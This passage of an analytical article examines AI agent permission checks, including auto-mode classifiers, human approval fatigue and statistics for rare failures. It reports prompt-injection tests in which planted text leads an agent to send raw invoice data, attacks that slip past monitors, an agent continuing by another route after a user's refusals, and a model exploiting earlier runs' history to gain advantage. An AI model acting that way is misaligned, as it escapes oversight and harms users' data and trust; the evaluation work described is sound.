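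Anthropic commissioned one test of both products from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of how well the checks work, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the checks switched off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. With full access, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), an independent developer,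 wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### When the request is ambiguous

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask an agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Some prompts name the exact target, while others say only that something "could use attention". The prompts also vary in whether they involve a single item or a range of items, and whether the environment is low-risk or high-risk. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on, and placed similar but off-limits items nearby.

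Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 unsafe and 111 safe. Auto mode missed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the safe ones (19.8%). The classifier did not evaluate 51 of the 115 missed actions. That explains only a small part of the gap between the 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%, because the classifier let through 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did evaluate.

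Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They designed their prompts to be on the boundary of what the user had authorised, whereas Anthropic's examples arose by accident in everyday work. Telling two similar jobs apart requires information about who owns each one, which a classifier that can't read tool results often can't get. More explicit wording didn't clearly help. The miss rate was 81% for the most explicit prompts and 88% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

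The classifier was stricter in high-risk environments, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false block rate rose from 9% to 35%. A team that relies on auto mode on live systems should therefore expect it to block more legitimate commands and still miss most of the ambiguous mistakes.

The check missed 81% of unsafe actions but still stopped 27 of them, with 22 false blocks. That is a good trade if an unsafe action does more harm than a retry. The check raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, partly because it blocked some work the user had authorised.

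The test used simulated tools, one agent model and one run per prompt. Another Claude model judged whether each action was safe, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 judgements checked. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

### Showing the check what a command does

Giving a check better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving its threshold reduces one but increases the other. Wu and colleagues point out that a command's wording may reveal little about its effect. The same instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program can be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment that it can restore, and records which files changed and what the command tried to send. A language model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request.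 Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

The researchers compared Caper with Claude Code's auto mode, using the same agent and the same approving model. On 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, the agent did harm in 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks in which the requested command had a damaging side effect, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. Both checks used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model, so the results describe auto mode's design more than the product people use.

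The clearest evidence comes from pairs of tasks that looked identical but differed in whether the command did damage. Giving Caper's approving model the report of effects reduced the share of harmless versions it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of damaging versions that ended in harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. Changing the model's threshold could not have reduced both errors, because without the report the model could not tell the two versions apart. The researchers built these pairs to demonstrate this difference, so the improvement in everyday work is probably smaller.

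A trial run works only for reversible effects. Caper disconnects the network because restoring files can't unsend a message. An invoice agent can't pay a supplier on a trial basis either, but before releasing a payment, its payment system could show the approval check which account would receive the money and whether a person had verified that account. In the coding tests, trial runs added about half a second to each approved command, and the approval decisions took no longer than they did without the report.

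### Apollo's retest and the change of default

Anthropic also tried giving its classifier more evidence. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past auto mode. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. When Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

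The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. If the miss rate on those attacks also started at 12%, it would have ended at nearly 8%. But Anthropic gave no false block rate for the improved classifier, and a check can always catch more attacks by blocking more actions overall. The 7% also doesn't replace the 17% from March, because the attacks were deliberately malicious and Anthropic warns against reading the result as the miss rate on real traffic.

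Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had set a different mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. In an October 22 update, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

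In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who were skipping permission checks altogether, for whom a 17% miss rate was a large improvement. It conceded that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. Making auto mode the default also affects those careful reviewers, but Anthropic now argues that few such people exist, based partly on an experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its configuration guide explains how to make chosen commands always prompt for approval, even in auto mode.

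The October rollout extends the check to uses that Anthropic's published data doesn't cover. Anthropic says the data, published in August, is specific to Claude Code, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. Mistakes are harder to reverse when someone uses a Claude app to send email or edit shared documents, and the published error rates don't show how often the check would fail in those cases.

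## What human reviewers catch, and when escalation becomes too frequent

Escalating is the safe choice only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the case. Anthropic tested this in the experiment it used to justify making auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

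Adding a tester behind the classifier would also have helped little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Someone protecting their employer's database might check more carefully. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe prompts the testers refused. These problems probably don't reverse such a large gap, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what a conscientious engineer would catch.

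Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People caught more in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful.

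| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The people and tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but how often bad requests appeared may explain part of the gap. Reviewers who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep reading. Dangerous actions are presumably much rarer in everyday work than in the two studies with the better results, so reviewers probably do worse in practice than those results suggest.

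### Fatigue and automation bias

Testers in Anthropic's study stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. Some of the decline may arise because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later group. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default.

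Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, however, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system proposes, is a more likely cause. Sending fewer prompts does little to reduce it. Some of Yan's participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. They then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Perhaps they felt the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the study wasn't designed to show why.

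Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help much either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, and the difference remained. The results are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they suggest that training on the risks would be a weak remedy.

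### Rejecting a command and rejecting a plan

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 3% rate would be perfect if users rejected exactly the commands that deserved it. Plans also invite a different kind of objection, because a user may reject one just to get a different design.

Even so, the contrast suggests that people will push back when they understand what they are approving. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, before the work starts. A command comes up partway through and is often hard to understand without seeing the steps around it. A team could therefore ask a person to approve the plan, then use an automatic check to compare each later action with it. This wouldn't cover dangers that appear only after the work starts, such as instructions planted in a file.

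### What weak review does to the threshold

When a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the action threshold is 1 − 1/((1 − m)R), as derived earlier. The catch rates from Anthropic's study change this threshold a great deal.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Threshold at R = 50 | Threshold at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 99% |
| 89% (auto mode) | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 17% (testers, early) | 88.2% | 94.1% |
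| 13.6% (testers, overall) | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| 5% (testers, after 50 prompts) | 60% | 80% |

At R = 50, the confidence threshold for acting without review falls from 98% to about 85% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors. Lowering the threshold saves the company from paying for useless reviews, but it leaves nearly all of the loss in place. When the agent is 85.3% sure, for example, acting has an expected loss equal to the price of about 7.4 reviews. Escalating costs the same, because the company pays for one review and still expects to lose the price of about 6.4 more from errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer caught every error, escalating would cost only the price of one review.

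The invoice example shows how much money better review could save. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad invoices, agent A would cost $45,080 per 1,000 invoices. Of that, $38,880 would come from bad invoices that the agent correctly escalated and a person then approved. Suppose, again using invented figures, that reviewers spent twice as long on each case and caught half of the bad invoices. The extra review time would cost $1,200 and prevent $16,380 in losses.

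Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when the agent escalates more often. If a queue contains ten bad invoices and the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, 1.2 more get through on average, a loss of $600, or the price of 120 reviews. A needless escalation can therefore cost more than the $5 of time it takes, because it leaves reviewers with less attention for other cases.

### A prompt that shows the consequence

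Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

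Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

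The last prompt quoted the user's original instruction and included a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the records that statement was based on.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study was small and exploratory. People also refused more harmless requests when they had more to read.

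The fullest prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest, which costs 23 cents at $50 an hour. For an invoice with a 5% chance of being wrong, catching another 31% of errors would save about $7.70 on average. Even a tenth of that improvement would pay for the extra time.

### How people switch the prompts off

People who tire of prompts can stop reading them or turn some of them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data by itself. In addition, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

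Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with its protections off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports involved both). People rarely file a report when automatic approval works well, so these counts don't measure the risk of using it.

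A stricter rule can put fewer dangerous actions in front of a person if it leads more users to bypass it. In an invented example, one rule prompts for 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of users bypass it, so people see 72% of those actions. A stricter rule prompts for all of them, but the extra interruptions lead 40% of users to bypass it, so people see only 60%. This assumes that users who bypass the prompts and users who don't run equally dangerous actions. An accounts clerk with a long queue can also bypass review by ticking "select all" and approving everything at once.

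### When the queue grows

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive each week. In the earlier calculation, agent A ought to escalate 400 of them. Reviewing those takes 40 hours at six minutes each, but the clerk has only 32 hours, enough for 320. The queue grows by 80 a week, and after ten weeks 800 invoices are waiting. If the clerk reviews them in order, a new one waits two and a half weeks.

About 302 of the 400 invoices escalated each week are fit to pay. If the company misses a $20 early-payment discount on each of these because of the wait, it loses $6,040 a week, roughly twice the $3,000 that the whole arrangement was supposed to cost. The clerk could keep up by spending 4.8 minutes on each invoice instead of six, but the first step they skip might be phoning a supplier to check its bank details.

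A team also needs some spare capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is

review time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With six-minute reviews, the average is 30 minutes when u is 80%, two hours at 95% and ten hours at 99%. A manager who sees a reviewer idle for a fifth of the day may be looking at the reason urgent cases get a quick answer. Taking the riskiest cases first also helps, since the long waits then fall on cases where delay costs less.

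Coding agents can send too many requests for a developer to review carefully. In OpenAI's example, manual approval would have produced 720 requests in 10,000 actions. At 33 seconds each, the pace for Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt, a developer would spend more than six and a half hours reading them.

### Trauma triage and its tolerances

Hospitals faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Bedside monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that staff can become slow to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Trauma care has also set explicit limits for needless and missed escalations, called over-triage and under-triage. Over-triage means calling the full trauma team for a patient without severe injuries, and under-triage means failing to call it for a patient who has them.

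Medical papers that cite the American College of Surgeons give the same maximum acceptable rate for under-triage, about 5%, but different ones for over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* accepts up to 35%, *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* 25% to 50%, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* up to 50%. The American College of Surgeons (2026) released new standards in October 2026 that take effect a year later, so these limits should be checked against that edition before they are used elsewhere.

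All these versions allow far more over-triage than under-triage, because a missed injury can kill. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German paper, cites a study in which the death rate was 30% among patients who met a criterion for the full team but didn't get it, compared with 21% among correctly triaged patients. The groups may have differed in other ways. The German paper also calls over-triage a particular burden outside normal hours, when few staff are available. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* warns that calling the team can harm the care of other patients unless hospitals balance the demand. An escalation that is harmless during the day may therefore be dangerous at night.

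The limits don't transfer directly to agents, because the definitions vary. According to *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, a study from Stockholm, the College measures under-triage as a share of the patients who didn't get the highest level of response, while Swedish guidelines measure it as a share of the severely injured. The two definitions give very different results for the invoice agents.

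| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-triage: share of escalations that were unnecessary | 62.5% | 25% |
| Under-triage, College definition: share of paid invoices that needed a person | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Under-triage, Swedish definition: share of invoices needing a person that the agent paid | 10% | 40% |

Agent B meets the 5% limit under the College's definition even though it pays 40% of the invoices that needed human review. Agent A misses far fewer of these invoices but exceeds every version of the over-triage limit.

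Hospitals also struggle to meet the limits. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* found under-triage rates of 15.3% to 84.6% in seven studies, none of which met the 5% goal. It calculated those rates as shares of the severely injured, so part of the gap may come from comparing them with a limit meant for the other definition.

### What a reviewer needs

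A useful escalation gives the reviewer enough information to disagree with the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show little more than a raw command on a single line. For a change of bank details, the clerk needs the old and new account numbers, the source of the request and the phone number already on file. Those facts should come from the company's records, because an agent fooled by a fraudster will write a convincing summary. Hossain and colleagues followed this principle in their prompt, which uses a separate monitor to record what the agent did. The monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a test, so a reviewer who relied on it entirely would miss some.

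Reviewers also need time that is protected from deadlines. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, he wouldn't read anything the agent produced. If a company makes reviewing part of someone's job, it should reduce their other work to match.

Each case should have a named owner. In a shared queue, every clerk can assume that a colleague knows the supplier. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion article by a technology chief at a networking company, argues that when approval becomes a ritual, it is hard to say afterwards who was responsible. It offers no data on this, but a company can test it by asking who would have to explain a particular payment if it turned out to be fraudulent. That person should have the authority to stop the payment.

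Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. A clerk whose manager counts only cleared invoices has a reason to approve them. The agent must also comply with a refusal as the reviewer meant it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed another person who refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits he had set. The researchers recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If a clerk refuses to pay a suspicious bill, the invoice agent shouldn't be able to split it into two smaller payments and try again.

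## Measuring rare and serious failures

Suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 3,000 invoices, and the agent never sends money to an unverified account. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 3,000, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no failures in a test of this size.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

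(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in a test of n invoices, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. For 3,000 invoices, that bound is 0.1%. At 10,000 invoices a month, the agent could still be sending 10 payments a month to unverified accounts. A single failure in the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 16 payments a month.

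The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths or complications among their patients. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, it slightly overstates the upper bound. After 20 trials without a failure, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

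Small tests therefore reveal very little about rare failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is sensible early in development, when each change to the agent has a large effect, but an agent that passes all 50 tasks could still have a failure rate of almost 6%.

In the earlier example of changes to bank details, the agent would be cheaper than a clerk only if it got fewer than one request in 9,100 wrong. Showing that takes about 27,300 requests without an error. The company receives 200 a month, so collecting that many from live requests alone would take more than 11 years.

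Aviation faces the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through flight tests would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The evidence therefore has to come largely from the design. The same is true for an agent's worst failures, which is another reason to remove a permission instead of trying to prove that the agent won't misuse it.

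### An upper bound is not an estimate

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting a cautious figure like the 0.1% into a cost calculation can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a payment to an unverified account costs $10,000 (an invented figure). At 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 per invoice, so the company should pay $5 to have a person check each one. But 0.1% is close to the worst rate the test allows. If every rate was equally plausible before the test, the average rate afterwards is about 1 in 3,000. The expected loss is then $3.33 per invoice, which is less than the $5 check, so checking every invoice wastes money. A team that knows something about similar agents should also use that knowledge when estimating the rate.

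*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together compounds their pessimism. Suppose the team watches for ten kinds of serious failure and sees none of them in its 3,000 tests. The bound for each kind is 0.1%, so the ten bounds add up to 1%. But since the tests contain no serious failure of any kind, the bound for all ten together is still 0.1%.

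### Why similar tests count for less

The rule of three applies to independent trials. Suppose the team wrote only 300 invoices and had a language model produce ten versions of each, with different names and amounts. If the agent treats all ten versions alike, the team has run 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1%, or 100 payments a month.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests of language models. One of them, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Accounting for this made the margin of error about three times as wide, so DROP was only as informative as roughly 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the margin grew by only 10%, so the size of the correction depends on the test.

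Miller's correction depends on whether errors fall in the same groups. A test with no errors can't show this, so the team can't calculate the discount. The cautious choice is to count only the 300 original invoices.

Running the same cases again helps even less. It averages out the agent's variation from run to run, but not the variation that comes from which cases the team happened to pick. In one of Miller's examples, where some questions are much harder than others, no number of reruns can remove more than two thirds of the variance. Reruns can expose an occasional failure on a familiar invoice, but not a failure on a kind of invoice the team didn't include.

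Runs can also affect one another. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts at the same task. Each run therefore needs to start from a clean copy of the system.

### An interval for the 17% miss rate

Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions, so it represents about 9 misses. The usual textbook method gives a range of 7% to 28% for the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. After a test with no failures, the method gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true failure rate is known exactly.

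They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian equivalent. These are the Wilson intervals for auto mode's published error rates, assuming independent cases.

| What Anthropic measured | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |
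| Misses among 1,000 synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

So the published figure that matters most for safety is the least precise. The count of 9 is a reconstruction and may not be exact, because both rates may be averages over several runs, as the fast filter's 6.6% suggests. Extra runs wouldn't narrow the interval much, because there would still be only 52 different actions.

The fast filter's interval is roughly 2% to 16%, which overlaps with the 9% to 30% for both stages. This overlap doesn't mean the two designs might be equally safe, because the reasoning stage can only release blocked actions and so can't reduce the number of misses. When comparing any two systems, Miller advises testing both on the same cases and analysing the difference case by case, which removes the variation caused by some cases being harder than others.

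An interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling one kind of case. On the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, auto mode's miss rate was 81%, with an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. This is far above 9% to 30% because a miss rate depends on both the check and the cases used to test it.

### From a miss rate to a number of incidents

A miss rate doesn't tell a company how many incidents to expect. That also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous:

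expected incidents = actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate

The shares of dangerous actions below are again assumptions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous attempts in 100,000 checked actions | Expected incidents (17% missed) | If the miss rate is 9% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 9 to 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.3 |

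Uncertainty about the miss rate changes the forecast by a factor of about three, while uncertainty about the frequency of dangerous actions changes it by a factor of 100. A team that wants a better forecast should probably focus on estimating that frequency.

To measure how common dangerous requests are, someone would have to read each denied request and judge it, because counting denials is not enough. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests. It wrongly denies about 0.9% of acceptable requests, which alone would account for six or seven denials. Correcting for both of its error rates gives an estimate of less than one dangerous request in the 720, but with so few denials the true number could easily be zero or several.

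Small risks add up over a long task. If each action has a probability e of causing an incident, a task of s actions has at least one incident with probability

1 − (1 − e)^s

In the first row of the table, 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses 17% of those, so e is 0.017%. A task of 100 actions then has a 1.7% chance of an incident, and a task of 1,000 actions has a nearly 16% chance. An agent that can work for longer needs a lower error rate per action to keep the same risk per task.

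The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may make a dozen harmful changes in a row. Clustered errors affect fewer tasks but do more damage in each. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for agents, also describes how small early deviations set off errors the agent can't recover from.

### Succeeding every time

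An agent that handles a case correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the best, but a customer waiting for a refund gets only one attempt. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%.

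To estimate pass^k, a team runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. It then works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This estimate is too noisy to rely on for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. With 9 successes in 10 the estimate would have been 20%, and with 7 it would have been zero. The formula is unbiased, so averaging over many tasks reduces the noise.

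Comparing pass^k with the average success rate shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. One model in *LOGIGEN* succeeded on 81.6% of retail tasks and had a pass^4 of 56.1%. Its pass^4 would have been about 44% if every task had been equally hard, so the model was evidently reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. GPT-4o, the best model in the original *τ-bench* results, averaged 61% on retail tasks. Its pass^8 was just under 25%, but would have been about 2% if the tasks had been equally hard.

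Failures are easier to manage when they are concentrated in one type of case. If the invoice agent always mishandles credit notes, one test with a credit note will show it, and the company can send credit notes to a clerk. The company can't pick out a type of invoice to test or send to a clerk if the agent fails at random, once in 1,000 attempts, on any invoice.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The newer models were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

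An overall score can also hide a failure on one kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, separates tasks where the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning they never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on only 11.1% of them. One of those 11 got all three attempts right on 31% of the tasks where it should go ahead. It faced only 18 tasks that called for a change of course, so its zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

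Neither measure accounts for how bad the failures are. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how consistency changes as tasks get longer, observes that an agent with a 50% success rate can fail catastrophically in its other attempts. For a never-ship failure, a team can redefine success as finishing without the forbidden action, then measure how often that holds across every run.

### Where the test cases come from

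Ordinary traffic is the best source for measuring false blocks because it contains acceptable actions in their real proportions, but it contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses. OpenAI gives this reason for measuring usability on real traffic and safety on synthetic cases.

Curated incidents, such as Anthropic's 52, are real, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. Synthetic cases are easy to produce and can cover dangers that haven't happened yet, but they are limited to what their designers thought of, and a thousand variations on a few ideas may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent cases. Red-teaming, in which people or models actively search for ways to make a system fail, finds weaknesses that the designers overlooked. It doesn't measure how often those weaknesses matter in normal use, so the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's attacks on auto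 mode can't be used to estimate the miss rate in ordinary sessions.

A silent trial avoids some of these problems. The invoice agent reads each real invoice and records whether it would pay or escalate, but a clerk decides as usual and only the clerk's decision takes effect. The company sees both kinds of agent error on its own invoices at no risk. The clerk must not see the agent's answer first, or the trial will partly measure how readily the clerk agrees with it. The clerk can also be wrong, so a second person should settle the cases where the clerk and the agent disagree. A silent trial is still subject to the rule of three. Three months without a failure, or 30,000 invoices, would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. The trial also can't show how fraudsters would behave once they learned that an agent was paying the bills.

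Wherever the test cases come from, they need to cover both unnecessary escalations and wrong autonomous actions. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that called for a search and questions that didn't, because a test with only the first kind would reward a model for always searching. Likewise, an agent that escalates everything would get a perfect score on a set containing only suspicious invoices.

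Mistakes in the answer key limit how low a failure rate a test can reliably measure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If one label in 100 is wrong, a measured failure rate of 1% could come entirely from bad labels, which would also obscure a true rate of 0.1%. Someone therefore has to read every apparent failure. This is practical in a test for very rare failures, since there should be only a few.

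### Weighting failures by severity

A simple count treats a duplicate payment and a fraud as equal. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules in each customer-service task, such as an unauthorised change or a wrong refund, and gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the worst violation in those tasks

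Both parts are necessary. Suppose 1,000 tasks produce eight minor violations and two severe ones, each in a different task. The average severity is 0.4 and the risk is 0.004. If an update removes six of the minor violations, the risk correctly falls to 0.0025, but the average severity rises to 0.625 and would, on its own, make the agent look more dangerous.

However, the weights are too close together for decisions about money. On this scale, four minor violations count as much as one severe violation. In the invoice example, an undetected change of bank details costs $45,500, which is 910 times the $50 it costs to recover a duplicate payment. A company that knows its costs should use them as the weights.

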